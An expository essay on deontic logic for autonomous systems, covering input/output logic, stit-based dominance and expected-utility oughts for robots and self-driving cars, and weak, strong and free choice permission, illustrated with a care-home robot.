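David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre took a different approach in 2000 with input/output logic. A norm such as "if you miss a dose, report it" is neither true nor false, though people can follow it, break it or repeal it. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) traces the logic's motivation to this point, which most deontic logics ignore by joining norms with "and", "or" and "not" as if they were statements. Input/output logic represents a norm as a pair (condition, obligation), without having to specify the worlds in which the pair is true. The logic is a procedure that takes facts as input and returns obligations as output.

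With ⊤ for a tautology, the care-home norms are (⊤, d), (d, ¬r) and (¬d, r). The simplest procedure, known as simple-minded output, runs as follows on the input ¬d:

1. Collect everything that follows from the input. The collection contains ¬d and ⊤, and it does not contain d.
2. Find the norms whose conditions are in the collection, and list their obligations. The pair (⊤, d) gives d, and (¬d, r) gives r. The pair (d, ¬r) gives nothing.
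3. Add everything that follows from the listed obligations.

The output contains r but not ¬r, so the robot ought to report. It also contains d, while the input contains ¬d, so the robot can detect the violation by looking for an output whose negation is in the input. The care home wanted this result after a failure: a duty to report, with the original duty still in force. Åqvist's systems cannot express it in the same way. In them, O(¬d | ¬d) is a theorem and O(d | ¬d) is false in the ranking, so the duty to deliver disappears once its violation becomes the condition. Parent and van der Torre count this among the main limitations of the traditional approach.

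The third step also puts d ∧ r into the output, so the pragmatic oddity has survived the change of logic.

Simple-minded output has factual detachment but lacks deontic detachment, because only facts can trigger a norm. A stronger operation feeds the output back in as input. Then the output d triggers (d, ¬r), and the output contains both r and ¬r. To prevent this, Makinson and van der Torre proposed in 2001 adding constraints, for example by using only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Before eight o'clock there are no facts yet, so all three norms can stay and the robot gets the right plan, d and ¬r. Once ¬d is a fact, (⊤, d) has to be removed, and the remaining norms give the right instruction, r.

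Constrained output loses the record of the broken duty, though, since it no longer contains d. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the drowning problem. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) likewise requires derived obligations to be consistent with the facts. In its example, a manager who does not review a budget ought not to submit it, and the duty to review it holds only when the failure to review is not assumed as a fact. An engineer could run both operations, taking the robot's instructions from the constrained output and its log of violations from the unconstrained one. To handle exceptions, the norm base also needs priorities. If the doctor cancels the dose, (c, ¬d) and (⊤, d) cannot both stay, and consistency alone does not determine which should go.

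Further operations allow reasoning by cases. Suppose the delivery log has failed and the robot does not know whether it made the delivery. One norm requires it to alert a technician if it did, and another requires the same if it did not. Simple-minded output yields no duty, because neither condition follows from what the robot knows. Basic output yields the duty to alert the technician.

In *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre used a computer to test a contrary-to-duty case with the same structure as the care home case. A company must process personal data lawfully, must erase the data if it has processed them unlawfully, and must keep them if it has processed them lawfully. It has processed them unlawfully. In standard deontic logic these sentences are inconsistent, so they imply absurd duties, including a duty to kill the boss. With simple-minded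 output, two automatic provers proved within milliseconds that the company ought to erase the data, and a countermodel finder correctly rejected two other proposed conclusions.

### What programs can now compute

For a long time, logicians had only lists of axioms for several of these systems. Such lists are poorly suited to automatic proof search because modus ponens lets a proof pass through any formula, and a program would have to guess which one. In the newer calculi, every formula in a proof is part of the formula to be proved, apart from some bookkeeping symbols, so a program has only finitely many possibilities to try.

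Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent built such a calculus for E. A successful proof search shows which norms and facts the conclusion depends on, and a failed one yields a countermodel, which is a small ranking of worlds. An engineer could use a program based on the calculus to check whether O r follows from the care-home norms and ¬d. The program could return a ranking much like the table above, which would show why the robot kept quiet. Deciding whether a formula is a theorem of E is in co-NP, as it is for ordinary propositional logic.

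F was harder because it requires that best worlds exist. Ciabattoni and colleagues gave it a calculus and a decision procedure in 2023, but their worst-case bound was exponentially higher, and they could not yet extract countermodels. They also derived a version of "ought implies can". In the care home, if the robot can fail to deliver and ought to report when it has not delivered, then it must be possible for it to report without having delivered. An engineer could use this to find a fallback duty that the robot cannot carry out.

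Rozplokhas closed the gap the following year with a method that covers all four systems. Any formula that is not a theorem has a countermodel whose number of worlds grows at most with the square of the formula's length. The problem is therefore co-NP-complete for F too, and one can translate it into propositional logic for a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values satisfying a formula. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* had already reported in 2019 that a version of E embedded in higher-order logic passed the usual contrary-to-duty tests.

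Most of these methods check whether a proposed obligation holds. *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (2023) provides efficient procedures for this check in a family of input/output logics. A robot more often needs to determine everything it ought to do now. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) presents the first automatic procedure for this task. Given a set of norms and some facts, the procedure returns a finite list of formulas from which every obligation in the output follows. It covers eight output operations and sixteen set-ups with constraints.

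Answer set programming is a third approach. Gupta and colleagues encode both kinds of detachment as constraints, and for the dog example their program correctly returns a world with a dog and a warning sign. But their encoding of Chisholm's example has a weakness. If one omits the fact that the man does not go, the program accepts two worlds, one in which he goes and tells his neighbours and one in which he does neither, because staying at home cancels the duty to go. For a care-home robot, this encoding would be no better than the single constraint d ∨ r.

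Hatschka and colleagues avoid this by using weak constraints, which a solution may break for a penalty. Each constraint has a weight and a level, and the solver minimizes the total penalty at each level, starting with the most important. If each care-home norm is a weak constraint, the only solution with no penalty is to deliver and not report. Once the program contains the fact ¬d, every solution breaks the first norm, and the one with the lowest penalty includes the report. The weights thus produce a ranking of worlds like Hansson's, and the solver finds the best world that the facts still allow.

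## What an agent ought to bring about

All the logics described so far express what ought to be the case, but a robot has to determine what it ought to do. Let t be "the patient receives treatment". On a ward with two robots and a nurse, O t can be true without anyone in particular having a duty to treat the patient, because the formula names no agent. Each robot could correctly derive that the patient ought to receive treatment and still carry on charging its battery. Changing t to "robot 1 treats the patient" doesn't help much, because the logic still represents the whole sentence as a single letter and has no rules about what an agent can do or prevent.

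The simplest way to connect the two is to define "the robot ought to treat the patient" as "it ought to be that the robot treats the patient". This is called the Meinong–Chisholm analysis, after the philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm. This definition would let engineers keep the operator O and add only a symbol for "sees to it that".

John Horty objected to the Meinong–Chisholm analysis with a gambling case in his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*. A gambler has five dollars and can either keep them or bet them. A winning bet leaves the gambler with ten dollars, and a losing bet leaves nothing. By the usual test, something ought to be the case if it is true in the best possible worlds. The gambler bets and wins in the best outcome, so it ought to be that the gambler bets. The Meinong–Chisholm analysis then implies that the gambler ought to bet. But this conclusion is unjustified,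 because the gambler can choose only whether to bet, not whether to win.

### Histories and choices

Horty built his own "ought" on stit logic (from "sees to it that"), which models time as a tree. A moment is a point in the tree, with one past and usually many possible futures. A history is a complete branch, which starts at the root and never ends. Whether the medicine will arrive depends on which branch the world follows, so a formula is true or false at a pair m/h, where m is a moment and h is a history that passes through it.

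An action available at moment m is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. Each history through m belongs to exactly one of the agent's actions. The agent chooses a set, while other agents and chance settle which history in the set comes about. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, list two further conditions. First, two histories that share a later moment must belong to the same action at m. Second, whatever different agents choose at the same moment, at least one history is compatible with all their choices, so no agent's choice can remove another's options at that moment.

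The stit operator comes in two main versions, where α is an agent:

- [α cstit: A] is true at m/h if A holds on every history in the action that α takes on h. The "c" honours the logician Brian Chellas.
- [α dstit: A], the deliberative version, also requires that A fails on some history through m, so that A was not bound to happen anyway.

In the first sense, but not the second, a robot sees to it that the sun rises.

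Suppose the care-home robot is on the ground floor with a resident's medicine. It can go to the lift, or it can wait for a nurse to collect the medicine on her next round. A porter may or may not take the lift first. If the lift is free, the medicine arrives on time. If the porter takes it, the robot misses both the lift and the nurse, and the resident gets no dose. If the robot waits, the medicine arrives late whatever the porter does. The designer gives each history a value:

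| | Porter leaves the lift free | Porter takes the lift |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | 0 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 |

Going is a set of two histories, and the medicine arrives on time in only one of them. The robot can therefore see to it that it goes, but not that the medicine arrives on time.

### Horty's dominance ought

Horty compares an agent's actions state by state, where a state is a combination of the other agents' choices. One action is at least as good as another if, in every state, each of its histories is worth at least as much as each of the other's. It dominates the other if the other is not also at least as good as it. An action is optimal if no available action dominates it. The dominance ought, ⊙[α cstit: A], is true at a moment if A holds on every history in every optimal action.

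In the example, going is better if the lift is free and waiting is better if it is not. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal. The robot ought to see to only what holds on all four histories, so it has no obligation to go and none to wait. Under the Meinong–Chisholm analysis, it ought to go to the lift because of the single history worth 10. If going were worth 6 instead of 0 when the lift is not free, going would dominate and the robot ought to go.

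Refusing to recommend the bet seems right for the gambler, but it is less useful for a robot, which will often face choices in which no action is best in every state. One remedy is to use probabilities. If the lift is free with probability 0.6, going has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, against 5 for waiting. Under an ought that compares expected values, going is the only optimal action, so it is obligatory. At a probability of exactly 0.5 the two actions tie and neither is obligatory, and below that the robot ought to wait, so near 0.5 a small error in the estimate can reverse the duty. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) ties the probabilities to the agent's beliefs, so two robots with different beliefs about the same lift can have different duties.

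A prover cannot search an infinite tree, so it needs axioms and rules for these operators. Murakami axiomatised Horty's logic in 2004 and showed that it is decidable, according to Bringsjord and colleagues, who used this version for a proof about two intensive-care robots. They stress that its "ought" must not be read in the Meinong–Chisholm way. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also axiomatise their belief-based logic and report that it is decidable.

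### Duties for self-driving cars

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) uses Horty's logic, under the name Dominance Act Utilitarianism, because it distinguishes four statements about a car: that it will change lanes, that it can change lanes, that it sees to it that it changes lanes, and that it ought to change lanes. If the car slides into the next lane on a slippery patch, only the first statement is true.

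In one example, a car is behind a slower one. It can stay in its lane, or pass by moving into the oncoming lane and risk a head-on collision. Every history in which it stays is worth more than every history in which it passes, so it ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, the best remaining histories are those in which it soon returns, so it ought to change back within two time steps. This second duty follows from the values, so nobody has to write it by hand. But anything else that is true on all the optimal histories also becomes a duty. If staying in lane also keeps the motor's energy use within some limit, the car ought to see to that too, even if energy played no part in setting the values.

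The logic also has a conditional ought, which works like Hansson's ranking applied to actions. It considers only actions compatible with the condition and compares them only on histories where the condition holds. Shea-Blymyer applies it to the forbidden fence, where having no fence is worth 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7. The owner ought to have no fence and, given a fence, ought to have a white one, without contradiction. But if every available history contains a fence, the duty to have none can no longer hold, since ⊙ applies only to what the agent can bring about. Shea-Blymyer counts this as a flaw, along with the logic's inability to express a true dilemma. Similarly, once the care-home robot has missed a dose and can no longer deliver it, ⊙ cannot express the original duty to do so.

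Unfinished duties do not reliably carry over from one moment to the next. Suppose a robot ought to see to it that it eventually visits a resident, does not see to it now, and could still do so at the next moment. In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) show that the duty can lapse, because a poor first choice can lead to a moment where some other course is optimal. They prove that the duty does carry over if the agent has acted optimally and no available history has yet fulfilled it. This guarantee does not cover a robot that has already chosen badly, which is when a designer most needs it.

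Their main case study is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division. The first rule is not to hit someone from behind. If c stands for such a collision, the rule could be written as ⊙[α cstit: ¬c], a duty to ensure that there is no collision, or as ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: c]], a duty not to bring one about deliberately. If a collision has become unavoidable, the first duty lapses, while the second remains and the car trivially fulfils it. The 2021 paper corrects the 2020 paper, which had described the first duty as staying in force even when nobody could meet it.

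The rule "Right-of-way is given, not taken" proved harder. The researchers first wrote it as a duty to see to it that either the car does not proceed or every other car has yielded. But if the car skids on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, this becomes a duty to make every other car yield. They replaced the formula with a duty to see to it that, always, if the car lacks the right of way, it does not proceed. I do not think this solves the problem, because with a material conditional, "if it lacks the right of way, it does not proceed" is true in exactly the same cases as "it has the right of way or it does not proceed", and their own proof still applies. A conditional obligation to hold back when the car lacks the right of way would lapse in a skid instead of becoming a duty to do something else.

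They also criticise the position that a car need only avoid accidents of its own. A car that brakes repeatedly may cause a crash between two cars behind it. On their reading, the Mobileye rules allow a car to refrain from refraining from causing such a crash. In stit logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so the rules allow the car to cause it. The complaint is fair, but the formula does not capture it well. A car sees to a crash only if the crash happens on every history in its action. If the drivers behind could still brake in time, some history in that action has no crash, so the car does not see to one. Facilitating an accident is weaker than seeing to it, and neither stit operator expresses facilitation.

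To find out whether a controller has a given duty, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas represent it as an automaton, a diagram of states and weighted transitions. Their algorithm works in two steps:

1. For each possible first action, it computes the highest and lowest values that can follow, and discards any action whose highest value is below another's lowest.
2. It uses a standard model checker, a program that tests a formula against a model of a system, to see whether each remaining action guarantees the outcome.

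A positive answer means that the car has the duty, not that it will fulfil it. The algorithm's comparison is also cruder than Horty's if the engineer treats other agents as part of the surroundings. For example, if going to the lift is worth 10 or 4 and waiting is worth 5 or 3, depending on the porter, going is better either way. But the ranges overlap, so the algorithm keeps both actions and finds no duty to go.

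### Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic

Robots that learn from rewards usually work with probabilities, which the dominance ought ignores. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, therefore introduced Expected Act Utilitarianism, or EAU. It keeps the tree and the cstit operator but replaces dominance with expected value. The quality Q of an action K is defined backwards from the end:

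- If no choice that affects the value remains after K, Q(K) is the sum, over the histories h in K, of Value(h) × Pr(h | m).
- Otherwise, Q(K) is the sum, over the moments m′ that may come next, of Pr(m′ | m) × the highest Q of any action available at m′.

An action is optimal if no other action at that moment has a higher Q. The expected ought ⊗[α cstit: A] is true at m/h if A holds on every history in every optimal action. Q is calculated as if the robot will make the best choice at every later moment, so the obligation rests on the same assumption.

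The formula A can contain a probability. If the lift is free 60% of the time, the robot has a duty to see to it that the medicine arrives on time with probability at least 0.6. It has no duty to see to it that the medicine arrives on time, because the medicine fails to do so on one of the two histories in going. In the original version, such a lower bound must hold whatever the robot does after its first action. If the robot also had to press a button at the lift, the duty would disappear, because the robot could stand in the lobby without pressing the button. Makarova and Abbas avoid this by evaluating the formula along the whole optimal policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

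Much of standard deontic logic carries over to what an agent ought to ensure. An agent can ensure whatever it ought to ensure, and it ought to ensure "A and B" exactly when it ought to ensure A and ought to ensure B. Ross's paradox also remains. An agent's obligations cannot conflict with each other or with another agent's obligations. If the robot ought to ensure that a resident wakes, the nurse cannot have a duty to ensure that the resident sleeps.

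When the value of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards, the optimal actions in EAU are those that maximise expected reward in a Markov decision process, the usual model for reinforcement learning. A learned agent's "obligations" are then whatever its reward function makes it aim for, whether or not the designer intended them. In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, a nurse robot ought to help a patient, as intended, but also has an unintended obligation to speed away afterwards with probability at least 0.4. Finding such obligations would be useful, but even short formulas can number over 100,000, and most are trivial. The researchers built a tool that learns from a person's ratings which obligations are interesting, and tried it with four graduate students on a small grid with a cliff. The students rated its suggestions 66 out of 100 on average, compared with about 13 for random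 valid obligations.

### Duties that hold whatever the payoff

The main objection to these logics is that they make obligations depend on payoffs. An obligation to speed away is an obligation only in the sense that the reward favours it. In the lift example, raising the value of waiting from 5 to 7 turns the duty to go into a duty to wait. That is reasonable for lifts, but a care home may want its robot never to enter a bedroom without knocking, however much time that would save. Under the dominance ought, the designer could ensure this by valuing every history with an unannounced entry below every history without one. Under expected value, even this is not enough, because an action with a small risk of an unannounced entry may still have the highest average. The designer would have to choose the numbers carefully and recheck them whenever the other payoffs changed.

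One reply is that "utilitarian" refers only to assigning values to histories. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that neither logic requires a particular ethical theory, so the values could come from a legal or religious code. Another reply is that designers can start from the duties. Bringsjord and colleagues enter duties as premises from a chosen ethical code, and grade outcomes with plus and minus signs to leave open how the outcomes are measured. Both replies show that the logic permits duties of this kind, but neither makes it easier to find numbers that produce them.

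Makarova and Abbas instead separate the duties from the mission. Their home-care robot earns rewards for quickly reminding someone to take her medicine, helping her shower and making breakfast. By custom, breakfast usually follows the shower, medicine follows breakfast except on fasting days, and she is allowed to linger over her coffee. The researchers express these customs as a deontic formula. They then look for the policy that earns the most reward among those that satisfy the formula, using an algorithm they tested on small decision problems. In theory, the formula still implies a second reward that would make compliance optimal, but nobody has to write that reward down.

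Makarova and Abbas concede that this hidden reward may not exist in the ordinary step-by-step form. Other researchers have proved that, for some requirements about behaviour over time, no such reward makes compliance optimal, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same holds for the formulas in EAU. The designer would then have to assign values to whole histories by some other criterion, and that criterion would be a logical statement of the duty itself. The utilities would add nothing, although stit logics of this family are supposed to derive duties from them. This concession seems to me decisive against deriving duties like knocking from utilities. The main theorem behind their algorithm uses only the formula that the policy has to satisfy, not the stit machinery. They also cite a stit logic of obligation by van Berkel and Lyon that has no utilities, so a designer can keep the histories,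 the choices and the stit operator without them.

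## Weak permission and strong permission

Standard deontic logic defines P p as ¬O ¬p, so it cannot distinguish a manager who has allowed the care-home robot to use the staff lift from one who has never thought about the lift. Von Wright separated the two cases in his 1963 book *Norm and Action*. An action is weakly permitted if the norm base does not forbid it, and strongly permitted if some norm explicitly permits it. The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin objected that if "permitted" just means "not forbidden", every norm base regulates every possible action and so has no gaps. Here, P p still means that p is weakly permitted, and Pₛ p means that p is strongly permitted.

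An action can be weakly permitted without being strongly permitted, and vice versa. If no norm mentions humming, the robot is weakly but not strongly permitted to hum in the corridor. Conversely, the manager might forbid the robot to enter bedrooms during the afternoon rest, while the catering supervisor permits it to enter any bedroom to collect lunch trays. If there is still a tray in room 12 during the rest, the robot is strongly but not weakly permitted to go in and collect it, because one norm permits entry and another forbids it.

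Von Wright excluded this second case by requiring that a strongly permitted act also be unforbidden. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, exclude it at a later stage. They allow norms to conflict, but not the obligations and permissions derived from them. A norm base may contain both norms about room 12, but the robot has to settle which one prevails before it derives an obligation or permission from them. Among derived permissions, Pₛ p always implies P p.

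### What an explicit permission adds

An explicit permission can make an exception to a prohibition. Suppose the robot must not enter bedrooms at night, but may do so if the resident's call bell rings. If the rules didn't mention the bell, the ban would still apply. An engineer could instead require the robot to enter when the bell rings, but then it would have to go in even if a nurse was already there. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) makes the same point about a sign that permits U-turns at traffic lights but should not oblige anyone to make one.

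The Mīmāṃsā school of Sanskrit philosophy, which spent about two thousand years interpreting the commands in the Vedas, held that every permission is an exception of this kind. In a chapter of *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi turn the school's principles into axioms. Under one axiom, if an act is permitted in some circumstances, then in general it is forbidden or there is a duty to refrain from it. For example, permission for a Brahmin in distress to sell goods implies that other Brahmins should not sell them. Acts that no norm covers, like the robot's humming, are not permitted in this sense, and the chapter calls them "extra-normative". An act also cannot be both obligatory and permitted in the same circumstances, because the permission would add nothing.

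The school also held that it is better not to do a permitted act. The chapter applies this to someone who promised to take part in a conference and withdraws because her daughter needs surgery. She may withdraw, but she still owes the organisers an apology. A robot that wakes a resident by answering a bell rung by mistake might owe an apology for the same reason. The formal logic does not yet include this preference for abstaining.

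A permission may be useful even when nothing yet forbids the act. Alchourrón retold a story about a hunting tribe whose new chief permits hunting on certain days without prohibiting it on the others. The hunters are dissatisfied because nothing has changed, and the Mīmāṃsā principles imply that they are right. But Alchourrón stressed that permissions matter when norms come from more than one source, as in a care home. Suppose the manager permits the robot to use the lift, and a nurse later enters a norm that forbids it. The ban would have taken effect at once if the manager had said nothing, but now it takes effect only if someone ranks it above the permission.

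This protection can extend to acts that the manager never mentioned. In input/output logic, an act is *dynamically* permitted if forbidding it would, together with the existing obligations, forbid something that a norm explicitly permits. The robot cannot take the lift without entering the lift lobby, so a ban on entering the lobby would also ban taking the lift. Entering the lobby is therefore dynamically permitted. A *static* permission, by contrast, follows from the existing obligations together with a permitting norm. Static permissions determine what the robot may do now, while dynamic permissions limit what the nurse can forbid without contradicting the manager.

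People also use permissions to tell others not to interfere, but the operator Pₛ alone does not express this. If a porter blocks the lift with a trolley, he violates no norm, because the manager's permission concerns only the robot. Governatori and colleagues describe a right as one party's permission that creates an obligation for another. The engineer would therefore need a second norm forbidding porters to block the robot. Von Wright worried that P does not convey a full permission in a social setting. *Overcoming von Wright's anxiety* (2024) responds with an "aggregate" conception of permission, based on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's analysis of legal relations.

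### Free choice permission

"You may take the lift or the stairs" normally means that the robot may take the lift and that it may take the stairs. Von Wright pointed out this reading, which logicians call free choice permission. With l for "the robot takes the lift" and s for "the robot takes the stairs", the principle is P(l ∨ s) → (P l ∧ P s). The principle is not valid in standard deontic logic, where P(l ∨ s) is true if the robot takes the lift or the stairs in at least one ideal world. If the robot takes only the stairs in every ideal world, P(l ∨ s) is true but P l is false.

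Simply adding the principle has absurd results. Let b be "the robot burns the letter".

1. l → (l ∨ b) (tautology)
2. P l → P(l ∨ b) (from 1, by inheritance for P)
3. P(l ∨ b) → (P l ∧ P b) (free choice)
4. P l → P b (from 2 and 3)

If the robot may take the lift, it may burn the letter or do anything else. In standard deontic logic, this leads to a contradiction before anyone enters any norms. The logic contains the pointless duty O(d ∨ ¬d) and, by axiom D, the permission P(d ∨ ¬d). By the reasoning above, that permission implies every permission, including permission for d ∨ ¬d to be false, which contradicts the duty.

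Separating P from O does not solve the problem, because none of the four lines depends on defining P as ¬O ¬p. Governatori and Rotolo keep classical logic and drop inheritance for strong permission. This is reasonable, since a norm that permits the lift does not explicitly permit "the lift or burning the letter".

They also reject the unrestricted free choice principle, using an example from table manners. Dinner guests may eat or converse, but they must not speak while eating. By unrestricted free choice, a guest who is eating would be both permitted and forbidden to speak. The robot would face the same contradiction if a fire alarm made the lift forbidden. Governatori and Rotolo therefore propose two guarded principles:

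- (Pₛ(p ∨ q) ∧ O ¬p) → Pₛ q. If one option is forbidden, the other is strongly permitted.
- (Pₛ(p ∨ q) ∧ P p ∧ P q) → (Pₛ p ∧ Pₛ q). If neither option is forbidden, both are strongly permitted.

During the alarm, the robot can conclude that it may take the stairs. On an ordinary morning, it can conclude that it may take either. The principle for ordinary mornings is useful only if strong permission differs from weak permission, because otherwise its conclusion would repeat two of its premises.

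A robot may need these separate permissions because other norms can depend on them. In one of Governatori and Rotolo's examples, an online shop lets customers whose clothes do not fit either exchange them or keep them and take a refund. Customers who are permitted to exchange an item and do so must return it in its original packaging. Without some form of free choice, one could not derive the permission to exchange, so the duty to return the item in its original packaging would never apply.

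The guarded principles still have a weakness that an engineer could easily run into. A manager might say "the robot may take the lift or not" to mean that the lift is optional. As a formula, this is Pₛ(l ∨ ¬l), and l ∨ ¬l is logically equivalent to b ∨ l ∨ ¬l. Burning the letter (b) then becomes strongly permitted if nothing forbids it, and so does everything else that is not forbidden. Governatori and Rotolo suggest an axiom that rules out strong permission for tautologies. The engineer would then have to enter two norms, Pₛ l and Pₛ ¬l.

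The choice of guard also affects which permissions follow. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi consider a version of free choice that checks only whether each option is possible. Taking the lift is equivalent to either taking it and burning the letter or taking it and not burning the letter, so with this guard, permission to take the lift implies permission to take it and burn the letter. They call this result debatable. Governatori and Rotolo's guard prevents it if burning the letter is forbidden and the logic keeps inheritance for O, so that a ban on burning the letter is also a ban on burning it in the lift.

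Nicholas Asher and Daniel Bonevac earlier proposed a different solution, in which p is strongly permitted if doing p normally incurs no sanction. Their logic handles cases like the fire alarm, but it does not allow replacing a formula with a logically equivalent one. Governatori and Rotolo object that, as a result, a card player's duty not to lead with a trump differs from a prohibition on leading with a trump.

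### Computing both kinds of permission

Governatori and colleagues compute both kinds of permission in defeasible logic, in which a rule's conclusion normally follows but a contrary rule can defeat it. A norm base consists of facts, rules and a ranking of conflicting rules. The arrow ⇒O introduces an obligation, and ⇒P introduces a permission. The norms about bedrooms at night become:

- r₁: night ⇒O ¬enter
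- r₂: bell ⇒P enter
- r₂ is stronger than r₁.

A rule applies when its conditions hold. To prove an obligation, the program needs an applicable obligation rule for it, and a stronger rule must override every applicable rule for the opposite. To prove a strong permission, the program needs an applicable permission rule, and only obligation rules for the opposite can block the permission. Two permission rules never conflict, so the robot can have permission both to enter and to stay out. An action is weakly permitted if the program can show that the obligation to avoid it does not follow.

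On a quiet night only r₁ applies, and the robot must stay out. When the bell rings, r₂ defeats r₁, so entering is both strongly and weakly permitted. If the engineer forgot the ranking, the two rules block each other when the bell rings, and the program can prove neither the ban nor the strong permission. Entering is then weakly permitted, because the ban does not follow.

Weak permission can therefore result from an unresolved conflict as well as from the lack of a relevant rule. This is worrying for a robot that by default does whatever is not forbidden, and the program should probably report which of the two it has found. *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, which also gives permissions their own rules, rejects this sceptical treatment of conflicts on the grounds that it discards usable obligations too early. It instead accepts a conclusion if at least one consistent way of applying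 the rules supports it.

The algorithm repeatedly simplifies the norm base:

1. It deletes every condition that the facts satisfy, and every rule with a condition that the facts contradict.
2. It marks an obligation or permission as refuted if no rule for it remains.
3. When a rule has no conditions left, it compares the rule with its opponents. If the rule prevails, it marks the conclusion as proved.
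4. It uses each result to simplify the remaining rules, and stops when a pass produces nothing new.

Governatori and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds exactly the conclusions the logic allows, in time proportional to the size of the norm base. They measure size by the number of rules plus the number of times a letter or its negation occurs in them. Each step removes symbols, so the number of steps cannot exceed the number of symbols.

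This speed requires a much simpler language than that of Åqvist's systems. Rules contain only letters, their negations, and these with O or P in front, so an engineer cannot write "the lift or the stairs" with ∨. The closest equivalent is an ordered list, ⇒P lift ⊙ stairs. The robot is strongly permitted to take the stairs only if a duty to avoid the lift defeats the permission for the lift. During a fire alarm, the list gives the same result as the guarded free choice principles. On an ordinary morning, it strongly permits only the lift, although the stairs remain weakly permitted.

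Obligations do not imply strong permissions in this logic either. The robot can have a duty to deliver the medicine even if no norm explicitly permits the delivery. If another rule depends on P deliver, an engineer would need to add that permission separately.

### Permissions for several agents

Permissions are harder to interpret when the result depends on what others do. Suppose two robots work in a corridor that stays passable if one of them parks in it but not if both do. The manager tells each robot that it may park anywhere as long as the corridor stays passable. If one robot parks there, whether the corridor stays passable depends on the other robot.

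Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, distinguishes actions that *ensure* an outcome, whatever the others do, from actions that *admit* it, which leave it possible. Ensuring corresponds to seeing to it in stit logic. In Shi's example, a new factory may dump any amount of a pollutant into a river as long as the fish survive. A combined total of more than 100 grams a day kills them, and an older factory upstream may dump up to 60. If the regulation permits every amount that admits the fish's survival, the new factory may dump up to 100 grams. If it permits only amounts that ensure their survival, the limit is 40. A fleet of robots needs the stricter reading because, in the corridor, a permission to do whatever admits a passable corridor would let both robots park there and block it without either breaking the rule.

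Shi combines this distinction with another, between some action and every action:

| | Ensure the outcome | Admit the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weak permission | Some permitted action ensures it | Some permitted action admits it |
| Strong permission | Every action that ensures it is permitted | Every action that admits it is permitted |

"Weak" and "strong" have a different meaning here, because neither depends on whether anyone wrote a permitting norm. The model lists each agent's permitted actions. An engineer could obtain this list from a norm base using a method like that of Governatori and colleagues.

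Shi's strong permission to admit an outcome satisfies free choice without any guard. Every action that admits p also admits p ∨ q, so if all the actions that admit p ∨ q are permitted, all those that admit p are too. Strong permission for p does not imply strong permission for p ∨ b, so the letter example causes no problem. But strong permission is very demanding. If even one action that leaves the corridor passable is forbidden, perhaps because it blocks a resident's door, the robot does not have strong permission to admit a passable corridor.

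With two or more agents, none of the four permissions can be defined using the other three, so expressing them all takes four operators. With a single agent and no chance events, ensuring and admitting are the same. Shi gives a complete set of axioms and an algorithm that finds the states in which a formula is true. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the model. The logic covers only single steps, so it cannot express a limited permission, such as allowing a robot one lift journey an hour.

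### Is strong permission a separate concept?

Alchourrón and Bulygin argued that norms permit things in only one sense, and that "weak" and "strong" describe how a permission arises within a system of norms. Other legal theorists, including Kazimierz Opałek and Jan Woleński, doubted that treating strong permissions as exceptions was useful, because such permissions add only a "strong indifference". Alchourrón and Bulygin rejected that claim.

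The care-home norms give some support to the sceptics. An engineer could delete r₂ and replace r₁ with the single rule "at night, if the bell has not rung, do not enter". The robot would then have the same prohibitions every night as before, without any permitting norm.

Governatori and colleagues reply that we need the distinction to tell permissions that override a prohibition from those that hold only because there is no prohibition. This reply is convincing when the norm base can change. Suppose a nurse later forbids the robot to enter any room where a resident is asleep. If a bell then rang in such a room, the robot would have to stay outside under the single rewritten rule, because the exception applied only to the old ban. If r₂ were still there, the new ban would not take effect in that case until someone ranked it above r₂.

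For a fixed norm base, the distinction between weak and strong permission matters mainly for rules that have a permission among their conditions, such as "if you are permitted to enter, knock first". In the logic of Governatori and colleagues, only a strong permission triggers such a rule. They also offer a small change, for readers who side with Alchourrón and Bulygin, that lets weak permissions trigger it too.

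## Norms that permit by default and norms that prohibit by default

Nobody can write a norm for everything a robot can do. An action that no norm mentions, such as the care-home robot's humming, falls into a normative gap. Designers use a closure rule to decide whether the robot may perform such actions. A permissive rule permits any action that the norms do not forbid, while a prohibitive rule forbids any action that they do not permit.

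Suppose the robot can do eight things. Its norms forbid it to wake a resident, to enter a bedroom unannounced and to open the drugs cabinet. They explicitly permit it to use the staff lift and to answer a call bell. They do not cover humming, moving a chair that blocks its way, or entering a bedroom after knocking. The robot has five options under the permissive rule and two under the prohibitive rule.

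In standard deontic logic, humming is either forbidden or permitted at any given world, because P means ¬O¬. But if a norm base doesn't mention humming, it is forbidden in some models of the base and permitted in others, so a prover can derive neither verdict. A closure rule draws its conclusion from that failure, which makes it different from another formula in the norm base. Governatori and colleagues stress that in their logic, failing to derive a prohibition differs from deriving its negation. The conclusion is also provisional, since the permission to hum no longer follows once the manager forbids humming.

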